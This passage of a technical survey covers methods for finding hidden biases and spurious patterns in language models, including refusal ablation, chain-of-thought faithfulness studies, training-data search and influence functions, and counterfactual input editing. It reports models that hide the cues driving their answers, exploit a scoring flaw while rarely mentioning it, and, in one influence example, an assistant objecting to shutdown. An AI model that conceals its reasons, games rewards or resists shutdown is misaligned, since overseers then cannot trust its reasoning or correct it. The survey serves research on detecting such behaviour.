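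Some post-trained models refuse to answer questions in bias tests, which may count a refusal as a fair response. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) made models less likely to refuse by changing their activations. They calculated a refusal direction in the same way as the steering vectors described earlier, by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. One version of the method removes the part of the activations along this direction. They then asked ten models to pick the group that best fits a description. Llama-3.1-8B picked "Black" as the race of a prisoner likely to reoffend 460% more often than an even choice between the races would give. It picked "American" as the nationality of a strong job candidate 810% more often. If the list had ten nationalities, that would mean choosing "American" 91% of the time instead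 of 10%.

The change to the activations might itself have created these preferences. Himelstein and colleagues checked this with BBQ and found that most bias scores barely moved. The score for questions about appearance, for example, went from 15.5 to 15.1. But refusals fell only from 73% to 69%, so the check mostly shows that the method had little effect there. When they took away the option to decline, refusals fell from 69% to 37% and stronger biases appeared.

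### How to read the tests

In Bai and colleagues' most striking example, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". Work by Sun and colleagues, who include Hofmann and Bai, makes this result harder to interpret. If the model takes the words as colours, the result may reflect phrases such as "black mood" rather than a belief about people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, biased pairings in Llama 3 70B fell to 38.5%, below the neutral level. They argue that a pairing should still count as biased if people could plausibly take it to be about race. The ambiguity of "black" and "white" does not affect the results for gender or dialect.

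Forced choices also show the direction of a preference better than its strength. A model that always gives its most likely answer would pair every negative word with the same group even if it preferred that group by only 51% to 49%. So the 91% in the example above doesn't necessarily indicate a strong association. A weak preference still matters if developers use the model to make the same choice thousands of times.

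In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study by Bai and colleagues, Jessica (2024) argues that such results should not be surprising. A model learns a huge number of associations, and fine-tuning changes only its responses to certain kinds of prompts, so someone can always find a prompt that brings out an unwanted association. Some associations with gender or race are also accurate or useful, for example in identifying stereotypes. Jessica suggests judging a finding by how often the task occurs in real use and how people do on the same task. By that standard, ranking job applicants matters more than pairing words.

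Bai and colleagues accept part of this, and warn against comparing their scores with those of people, because the human test measures reaction times. They also note that their decision tasks closely resemble their word lists, so the link between the two may be weaker in ordinary use. The evidence from refusals has a similar limit. If a model always declines to say which race is likely to reoffend, its hidden preference does no harm when it is asked that question, but the preference might affect a task the model does not refuse, such as summarising a prisoner's file. Himelstein and colleagues did not test such tasks in the experiments described here.

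### Explanations that leave out the deciding cue

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that a model's chain of thought can omit a cue that decided its answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

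They also found that the models' explanations left out the influence of stereotypes. The models had to say which of two people was, for example, buying drugs, and each question contained weak evidence against one of them. The models often relied on this evidence when it fitted a stereotype and dismissed it when it did not, without mentioning race or any other group identity in their explanations. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have little reason to suspect bias.

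These models wrote their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Reasoning models learn to do so through reinforcement learning, which might make the text a better record of how they reach an answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint:

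faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Anthropic also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a particular wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

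The formula counts every switch as an effect of the hint, although a model can also change its answer by chance. If a model switches to a given option 20% of the time with a hint and 2% without one, about one switch in ten would have happened anyway, and an accurate explanation of those switches would not mention the hint. Correcting for this would raise the scores somewhat, but they would still be far below 100%.

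### What written reasoning still reveals

Newer tests of open models found hints mentioned much more often in the reasoning itself than in the answer that users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search found acknowledgements in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives some extreme cases:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
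|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A developer who can read the reasoning would therefore notice many hints that a user would miss. But a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion and then dismisses it, so these figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. *Lie to Me* scored the same reasoning in two ways. A pipeline that combined text patterns with a small model rated 82.6% of it as faithful, while Claude Sonnet rated 69.7% as faithful. The two methods disagreed mostly on hints about what the user believed and hints that appealed to consistency. The models being tested were less likely to acknowledge hints that put social pressure on them than hints that involved breaking a rule.

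An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider an option it would otherwise have ignored, and the model might then choose that option because of the arguments it wrote down. Those arguments would still describe part of what produced the answer. Searching for the word "professor" cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model made up an argument to fit an answer it had already settled on. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites evidence that the second case also occurs, from a 2026 experiment in which probes showed that some models had settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning as if they were undecided.

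Written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replaced Anthropic's simple hints with ones that a model had to work through before it could use them. The models' reasoning then almost always revealed that they were using the hint. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore help to detect complicated plans, but it is less promising for the patterns in this report, because a surname, a dialect or the position of an option can influence a model without any written steps. Researchers have begun to automate the search for biases that models do not mention by changing a feature of the input and checking whether the answer changes.

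## Searching the training text for the source of a pattern

If a model's answers and explanations do not show why it favours a certain word or name, researchers can search its training text. They can count phrases and look for documents that match an answer, or they can estimate how much each document changed the model's behaviour. Both approaches require access to the training text, which few leading developers publish, so researchers have also tried to infer what the text contained from a model's internals.

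### Finding a phrase in a trillion tokens

Reading through a trillion tokens for every search would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In "the cat saw the dog", the words have positions 1 to 5. Sorting them by what follows gives:

| Position | Text from there on |
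|---|---|
| 2 | cat saw the dog |
| 5 | dog |
| 3 | saw the dog |
| 1 | the cat saw the dog |
| 4 | the dog |

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other in the list. To count "the", a program finds the first and last entries that begin with it by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each of these two entries takes about 40 halvings.

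The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the list. The index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up 10 terabytes, and one large computer built it in about two days. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. Liu and colleagues also indexed Dolma (3 trillion tokens), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion), and anyone can search all four through a public website.

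A query returns the number of times a phrase occurs and the documents that contain it. It can also combine phrases with "and" and "or", or list which tokens follow a phrase and how often. Someone who suspects a link between nurses and "she" could use these counts to compare the corpus with the model's probabilities, as Izzo did for the Pythia models. But a search for "The nurse said that she" misses sentences such as "The nurse picked up her bag", which express the same association in other words.

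Another tool, What's In My Big Data?, counts how often two terms appear in the same document, whatever the wording. It can overcount because models train on shorter pieces of text, and two terms that are pages apart in a long document may not be in the same piece. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted about 10,000 terms in the exact pieces that the OLMo models were trained on. This took 900 processors about a day, and the counts were close to those for whole documents.

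All of these searches require someone to suspect a pattern first. OpenAI could search its training examples for goblins because people had already noticed them in the answers. Searching number lists for "owl" would find nothing, even though training on the lists can pass on a preference for owls. A high count shows only that the model could have learned an association from the text, and the model may rely on something else.

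### From an answer to matching documents

*OLMoTrace* starts from the model's answer, so the user doesn't have to choose a search term. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models, whose complete training data are public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training, in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
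2. It keeps the stretches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, about 23 of them for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation, giving rare words more weight.

The first three steps, which need the most computing, take about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem in combinatorics, and the tool found a line of OLMo's calculation word for word in the post-training data.

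Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The tool can also miss a source that differs slightly in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool did much worse than a competing method on code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed, because each new name interrupts the match.

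Matches may also be in the wrong part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same method on a model's answers to moral questions. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the written reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. A small share is expected because a decision is probably only a few words long, but the decision is where a spurious pattern would do harm.

### Estimating the influence of a document

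The most direct way to test whether a document caused a model's answer is to retrain the model without that document. Doing this for every document in a corpus would take too much compute. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, use the trained model to estimate how removing a document would change the answer.

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N documents. Suppose we give a document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

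average loss(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the old minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(z), where the gradient ∇L(z) lists how much the loss on z would change for a small increase in each parameter. The parameters move until the average loss slopes back by the same amount. How far they have to move depends on the curvature H, which describes how quickly the slope changes:

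change in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Multiplying this by the gradient for a query q, such as a question with the model's answer, gives the change in the query's loss:

change in L(q) ≈ −ε ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the result is negative, the document makes the answer more likely. Adding one more copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N.

We can check the formula on a model that consists of a single number θ, with a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each example z. The best θ is the average of the examples. If 100 examples average 2, θ is 2 and H is 1. For a new example of 12, the gradient is 2 − 12 = −10, so the formula predicts that θ will rise by 10/100, to 2.1. The actual new average is 212/101 ≈ 2.099. For a query of 5, the predicted change in the loss is −0.3 and the actual change is about −0.292.

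With more parameters, H⁻¹ scales each part of the change. If the new document's gradient is equally large for two parameters, but the loss is 100 times as curved for one of them, that parameter moves only a hundredth as far as the other, because moving it would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus more.

### Why the curvature needs an approximation

H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop before then. The loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case H⁻¹ may not exist or may give misleading results.

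In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replace H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. The formula then estimates the effect of nudging the finished model towards z while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were, rather than the effect of training again from the start.

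They make the matrix manageable with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer of the network separately, and within a layer it treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients at the layer's output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the matrix would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces it with two matrices of a million entries each and a million correction factors.

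Computing the gradients of every document in a corpus still takes about as much compute as pretraining, and without a way to store or share them, every new query would take as much again. Grosse and colleagues shared the gradient computations between dozens of queries and scanned at least 10 million text sequences, a small part of the corpus.

### What influence looks like in large models

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was spread over many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of 10 million sequences, or 100,000 sequences, accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Adding a copy of even the most influential sequence would usually have changed an answer's probability only slightly. For famous quotations, however, the top results always contained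 the quotation itself.

Larger models also drew on texts that resembled the query in meaning, not just wording. One query was an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down and says it would like to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the top results used similar words but were about Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, they included a passage that a phrase search would not have found, a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew to stay.

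Word order mattered more than the researchers expected. They made up the statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much different training sentences influenced it. Reworded versions had a strong influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, they had about as much influence as the name alone. This fits the finding that models recognise a marriage more easily in one direction than in the other.

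Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models and left out some of the models' parameters, including those for attention. Some of the top results also seemed irrelevant, with nearly all the influence in a few tokens. The researchers marked these results as spurious but could not tell whether they were errors of the method.

### Tracing a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages of C4, the full training set of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores them for reuse. The index takes up 87 terabytes, compared with about 1.4 terabytes for an infini-gram index of the same corpus.

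They traced 5,415 facts and compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, which searches by similarity of meaning. One measure was how often the top ten passages included one that stated the fact. The other was how much the right answer's probability rose after one more training step on a retrieved passage:

| Method | Top ten include a passage stating the fact | Average rise in probability, in percentage points |
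|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. Many of these supported the answer only indirectly. For instance, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have predicted an Ethiopian city from the name, much as the models in the surname experiment predicted birthplaces.

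Searching the training text is useful for finding spurious patterns. When the model wrongly said that the title "Présent" was in English, the third-ranked passage was a website notice that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over. But some results were noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top-ranked passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

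*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) greatly reduces the storage needed. One uncompressed gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so storing one for every example in C4 would take nearly six million terabytes. The paper's method keeps only the most informative directions of each gradient and stores one bit per direction. This takes less than 16 kilobytes per example, or under six terabytes for all of C4. On models with up to 32 billion parameters, the method reproduced the rankings from uncompressed gradients about as well as older methods that used over 100 times the storage.

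*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) traced the behavior of a 70-billion-parameter model to 3.8 million examples, using up to 20 times less storage and time per query than an earlier method. Both studies traced the behavior of large post-trained models to their fine-tuning examples, so neither shows how much of the savings would remain on a full pretraining corpus.

### Tests with a known source

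TrackStar's results are hard to check because nobody knows which passages the model learned from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026, *Under the Influence*) therefore trained small models with and without the relevant text. For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and every sentence that mentioned only one, unless that name was too common.

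The model trained on all of Wikipedia got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported well enough right. When trained without the sentences that a co-occurrence count would have pointed to, it got 261 of these wrong but still got about 400 right. Some mentions under other names probably remained in the text, and a model can sometimes infer an answer from related facts. Still, the removed sentences were not essential for most of these facts.

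Sindlinger and colleagues then used three influence methods to trace the facts that the model had lost. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names in the fact, and 35% did in a model trained on another corpus. With one method, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names. Some of those may be real sources, since the researchers had also removed some sentences of this kind. When they traced grammar, up to 86% of the top sentences contained the right construction for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for "himself" and "herself", where keyword search scored 100%. The largest model was trained on only 5.6 billion tokens, so these figures may not apply to today's systems.

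The sources of a pattern are harder to find when many documents teach it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and varied how many documents taught each fact. The attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the query reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

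Yu and colleagues trace much of this to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). Once the model predicts a token with 99% probability, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other one. A fact that the model has learned thoroughly therefore leaves almost no trace in the documents that taught it, and the score of a long document comes mostly from unrelated words. Using the log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Website boilerplate that a model has seen thousands of times should cause the same difficulty, though their experiments did not test this.

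Finding influential documents also doesn't guarantee that removing them will help. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Coalson and colleagues that traced toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effect of changing the data.

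A list of top documents is least informative when a pattern comes from small contributions by very many pages, as the link between nurses and "she" probably does. Tracing one sentence about a nurse may also turn up texts that merely share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) tries to avoid this by tracing a direction in the model's activations that stands for a general concept, which someone still has to choose. The method matched the usual influence functions on several fine-tuning datasets, and simplified versions were more than ten times faster.

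### When the corpus is secret

If a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training corpus, the weights may still contain information about word frequencies in that corpus. The vocabulary contains some clues, such as the spam tokens in GPT-4o's. Merullo and colleagues looked for more clues in how a model represents facts.

For some relations, such as that between a country and its capital, a simple formula approximates how the model gets from one name to the other:

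activations for the answer ≈ W × (activations for the subject) + b

The same W and b work for nearly every country. Merullo and colleagues calculated them from eight examples per relation and tested them by trying to change the model's answers. For example, they used W to edit the activations for Miles Davis so that the model would output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument. The score is the share of such edits that worked.

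Across 24 kinds of fact, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names appeared together in the corpus. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). In OLMo-7B, the score averaged above 0.9 for kinds of fact whose names appeared together at least 1,000 times. That threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it did not matter how early in training the names reached the threshold.

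Merullo and colleagues then treated GPT-J's corpus as if it were secret. They trained a program to predict word counts from OLMo's scores, applied it to GPT-J, and did the same in reverse. The table shows how many estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count:

| Estimate based on | Answer's frequency, GPT-J | Answer's frequency, OLMo | Co-occurrence, GPT-J | Co-occurrence, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
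| Scores for the formula | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| The model's probabilities and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| The average count | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

For GPT-J, the scores clearly helped estimate the frequency of single names. For co-occurrence in OLMo, always guessing the average worked almost as well as using the scores. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since an estimate of 100 or 10,000 would count as correct for a name that occurs 1,000 times.

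Individual estimates could be much further off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus. The program estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but only 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. It estimated 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, about 346 times the actual number.

The method needs a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on models they can reach only through a chat window or a paid interface. It also covers only facts with a definite answer. Merullo and colleagues left out associations such as the one between pilots and men, because "pilot" does not determine "man" the way "France" determines "Paris".

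## Changing one feature of the input and comparing the answers

Anyone who can send text to a model can test it for a suspected pattern, even without access to its training text or weights. They change only one feature of an input and see whether the answer changes. The original and changed inputs form a counterfactual pair. Earlier sections described tests of this kind that used tweets in two dialects and reworded questions about Paris.

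### Why an edited pair can show a cause

Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of loan applications in formal English and 60% of those in casual English. The gap could come from the tone itself, or from something else, such as income, since people who write formally may also earn more. A researcher could compare only applicants with similar incomes, but they may still differ in their debts, their jobs or something nobody recorded. If the researcher rewrites each application in the other tone and keeps all the facts, a consistent difference in the decisions must come from the rewriting. A human loan officer might remember the first version, but a model can judge each version in a fresh conversation.

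Two methods from 2020 applied this idea to language models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs that differ only slightly from an original input, each with its own right answer. A model passes only if it gets every input in the set right, so a model with a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, would pass only 66% of sets of four. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, generated test inputs from templates. Templates work well for targeted tests but are brittle, as Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note in *UNMASK*.

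When an edit in a contrast set changes the right answer, the model's answer should change too. To find a shortcut, researchers make an edit that should not affect the answer and check whether it does. Both tests require choosing which feature to change, and newer methods leave this choice to a language model.

### Proposing features automatically

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look for features that influence a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its chain of thought. They call any such systematic influence a bias, whether or not it is unfair. They gave seven models three tasks: deciding whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 applications) or admit a student to university (1,500 applications). The method has six steps:

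1. A program sorts a task's inputs into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs, but none of the tested model's answers, and proposes features that might sway a biased person.
3. GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of each input, one with more of the feature and one with less or the opposite. GPT-5.2 rates a sample of the pairs, and the researchers drop features whose pairs too often differ in other ways.
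4. The tested model answers the original inputs. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the researchers drop that feature.
5. The model judges both versions of each input, starting with 200 pairs and continuing in stages. GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning wherever the decision flipped, and the researchers drop features that the model cited in more than 30% of those cases.
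6. A statistical test, McNemar's test, checks whether the flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain.

### Counting the flips

The models' answers are partly random, so the same application can get a different decision on a second try. A single flipped pair is therefore weak evidence that the changed feature affects the decision. If the feature has no effect, flips in the two directions should be equally likely. McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction and ignores pairs in which both versions got the same decision.

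Suppose a model judges 100 loan applications, each in a formal and a casual version. It approves both versions of 60 and rejects both versions of 30. Of the other ten, it approves only the formal version in nine cases and only the casual version in one. It has approved 69% of the formal versions and 61% of the casual ones, an effect of 8 percentage points. If each flip were a coin toss, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

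p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 22/1,024 ≈ 0.021

There is one way for none of the ten flips to favour the casual version and ten ways for exactly one to favour it. The factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction.

This result would pass the usual 5% threshold if tone were the only feature tested. But among 90 features with no effect, four or five would pass that threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of features, which gives 0.05/90 = 0.00056, and the result no longer passes. With twice as many applications and a split of 18 to 2, the effect would still be 8 points, but p would be about 0.0004, which is below the corrected threshold.

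Arcuschin and colleagues used even stricter thresholds in the early stages, because checking results repeatedly makes false positives more likely. They also stopped testing features that were very unlikely to reach significance. Together, these rules cut the cost by about a third.

### What the seven models favoured

The researchers found 52 effects that passed the test and that the models rarely cited. They averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. The table shows the number of models with each kind of effect and its size in percentage points:

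| Task | In favour of women | In favour of ethnic, racial or religious minorities | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | Fluent Spanish: 1 model, 4.0 |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | Correct English: 3 models, 2.1–4.8; formal tone: 2 models, 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 | None |

There are fewer than 52 separate preferences because o3 proposed some features in several forms. For example, some edits for gender changed the pronouns and others changed the first name.

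The paper's tables are easy to misread because each row is named after a hypothesis, whether or not the result supports it. The "Favors Male" row, for example, shows the approval rate for the male version minus the rate for the female version, so −0.050 for Gemma 3 27B in hiring means the model approved women 5 percentage points more often. Every gender effect in the study favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group.

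In one pair of loan applications, identical except for the applicant's ethnicity, a janitor stated an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application that described him as Caucasian, citing the income as a possible sign of fraud, and approved the one that described him as African American, citing the income as a strength. Across 1,490 pairs, changing the stated ethnicity changed the approval rate by 6 percentage points, and the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where its decision changed.

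These results seem to contradict those of Hofmann and colleagues, whose models judged writers of African American English more harshly. But their prompts contained only the dialect, whereas most of these edits used names, pronouns or an explicit label. The edit most like a dialect was English with grammatical errors, which counted against loan applicants. That is consistent with the earlier point that post-training can leave a model's judgement of a dialect in place. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence. Testing this would require comparing a model before and after post-training, because editing inputs can reveal a preference but not its source.

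The evidence that these effects exist is stronger than the evidence for their reported sizes. A third of the published confidence intervals include zero, even though the effects passed a strict significance test, because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups of applicants. That method ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. They call their figures lower bounds because their filters removed borderline cases, but keeping only significant results usually inflates estimates, since an effect is more likely to pass the test when chance has exaggerated it. The estimates also depend on how the edits are worded. When the researchers had the résumé pairs for Gemma 3 12B rewritten three times, the estimated advantage of Spanish ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 points.

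### Influences that the model mentions

The method is designed to leave out any influence that a model often cites, even a large one. In a hiring test, correct English raised the share of applicants chosen for an interview by 21.5 percentage points, far more than any effect in the table. Correct English doesn't count as a hidden influence because the model cited it in 79% of its responses.

Grok 4.1 Fast showed no hidden effects in admissions, largely because its answers often included guesses about applicants' backgrounds. It cited race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, its answers often mentioned an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant. The filter counts such a mention as citing the feature, so it would miss a model that dismisses a feature in its reasoning but relies on it anyway.

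To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to base its loan decisions on a given feature and hide this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini wrongly classified the reasoning as citing the feature. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers instructed the model to always approve or reject on that basis. Effects of a few points are harder to find. In five runs of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B, the method found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

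### What else an edit changes

A pair of inputs isolates a feature only if the edit changes nothing else that matters. Based on GPT-5.2's ratings, the researchers dropped 42% of the proposed features. They dropped the prestige of an applicant's school because some edits replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. They also dropped résumé length because GPT-4.1-mini shortened résumés by removing achievements and job details, so a preference for the longer version could be reasonable.

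Some edits that passed this check also changed more than the intended feature. In the published example for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a holiday to relax and have a great time, while the formal applicant wants to take the family on holiday. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and approved the formal one, but the mention of family may have affected the decision.

The example for Spanish has a similar problem, because the edit also added experience in translating documents, which an employer might value. To test whether the effect held for languages in general, Arcuschin and colleagues ran 200 pairs per language on four models. Spanish raised the share of applicants chosen by 3.5 to 5.0 points in all four. French raised it by at most 2 points, German by at most 1, and Mandarin by 5.5 in one model and at most 2.5 in the others. The researchers think this pattern points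 to an ethnic or cultural association with Spanish. But none of these effects passed the corrected test, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the model in which they had found the original effect.

### Shortcuts written as rules

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, makes part of this checking exact by writing each feature as a line of code that returns true or false for a given text. One rule returns true if the second sentence of a pair contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word. A program can apply the rule to the whole training set, then apply it again after an edit to confirm that the feature is gone. Such rules can't capture topic, style or meaning.

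Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa after training them on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from earlier sections. GPT-4o read small batches of training pairs without their labels and proposed 625 rules. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the researchers had 172. They then measured how strongly each rule was associated with a label in 70% of a 5,000-pair sample, and checked the result on the other 30%. The measure was the odds ratio:

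odds ratio = (odds of the label when the rule is true) / (odds of the label when it is false)

For example, when the second sentence contains a negation, it contradicts the first in 53% of pairs, compared with about 28% when it doesn't. The odds of a contradiction are 0.53/0.47 = 1.13 with a negation and 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 without one, so the odds ratio is about 2.9.

The ten highest-scoring rules went on to the next stage. To test whether the models relied on these features, the researchers had GPT-4o edit pairs to remove each feature while keeping the right answer the same. The rule confirmed the removal, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checked the answer. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a feature as a shortcut if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01. BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa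 on six. These are five of them:

| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability, in points | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
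| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "All", "every" or "always" in the first sentence, "no", "none" or "never" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The method thus rediscovered word overlap and negation, which researchers had found by hand in 2018 and 2019. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on it. The second-to-last row supports this better than the last row, which they use as evidence. In the second-to-last row, with 78 edited pairs, RoBERTa showed almost no sign of relying on a feature that BERT used. The test in the last row had only 27 pairs and, by their estimate, a 34% chance of detecting the effect. BERT's probability fell almost as much in that test as it did for negation, so BERT may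 well rely on that feature too.

The rules can also help weaken a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to reweight the training data so that the features predicted the labels less well. They combined this with a method that discourages a model from relying on those features. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test designed to break the word-overlap rules, rose from about 52% to 65%, while its MNLI score fell by no more than 1.2 points.

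### Which shortcuts are spurious

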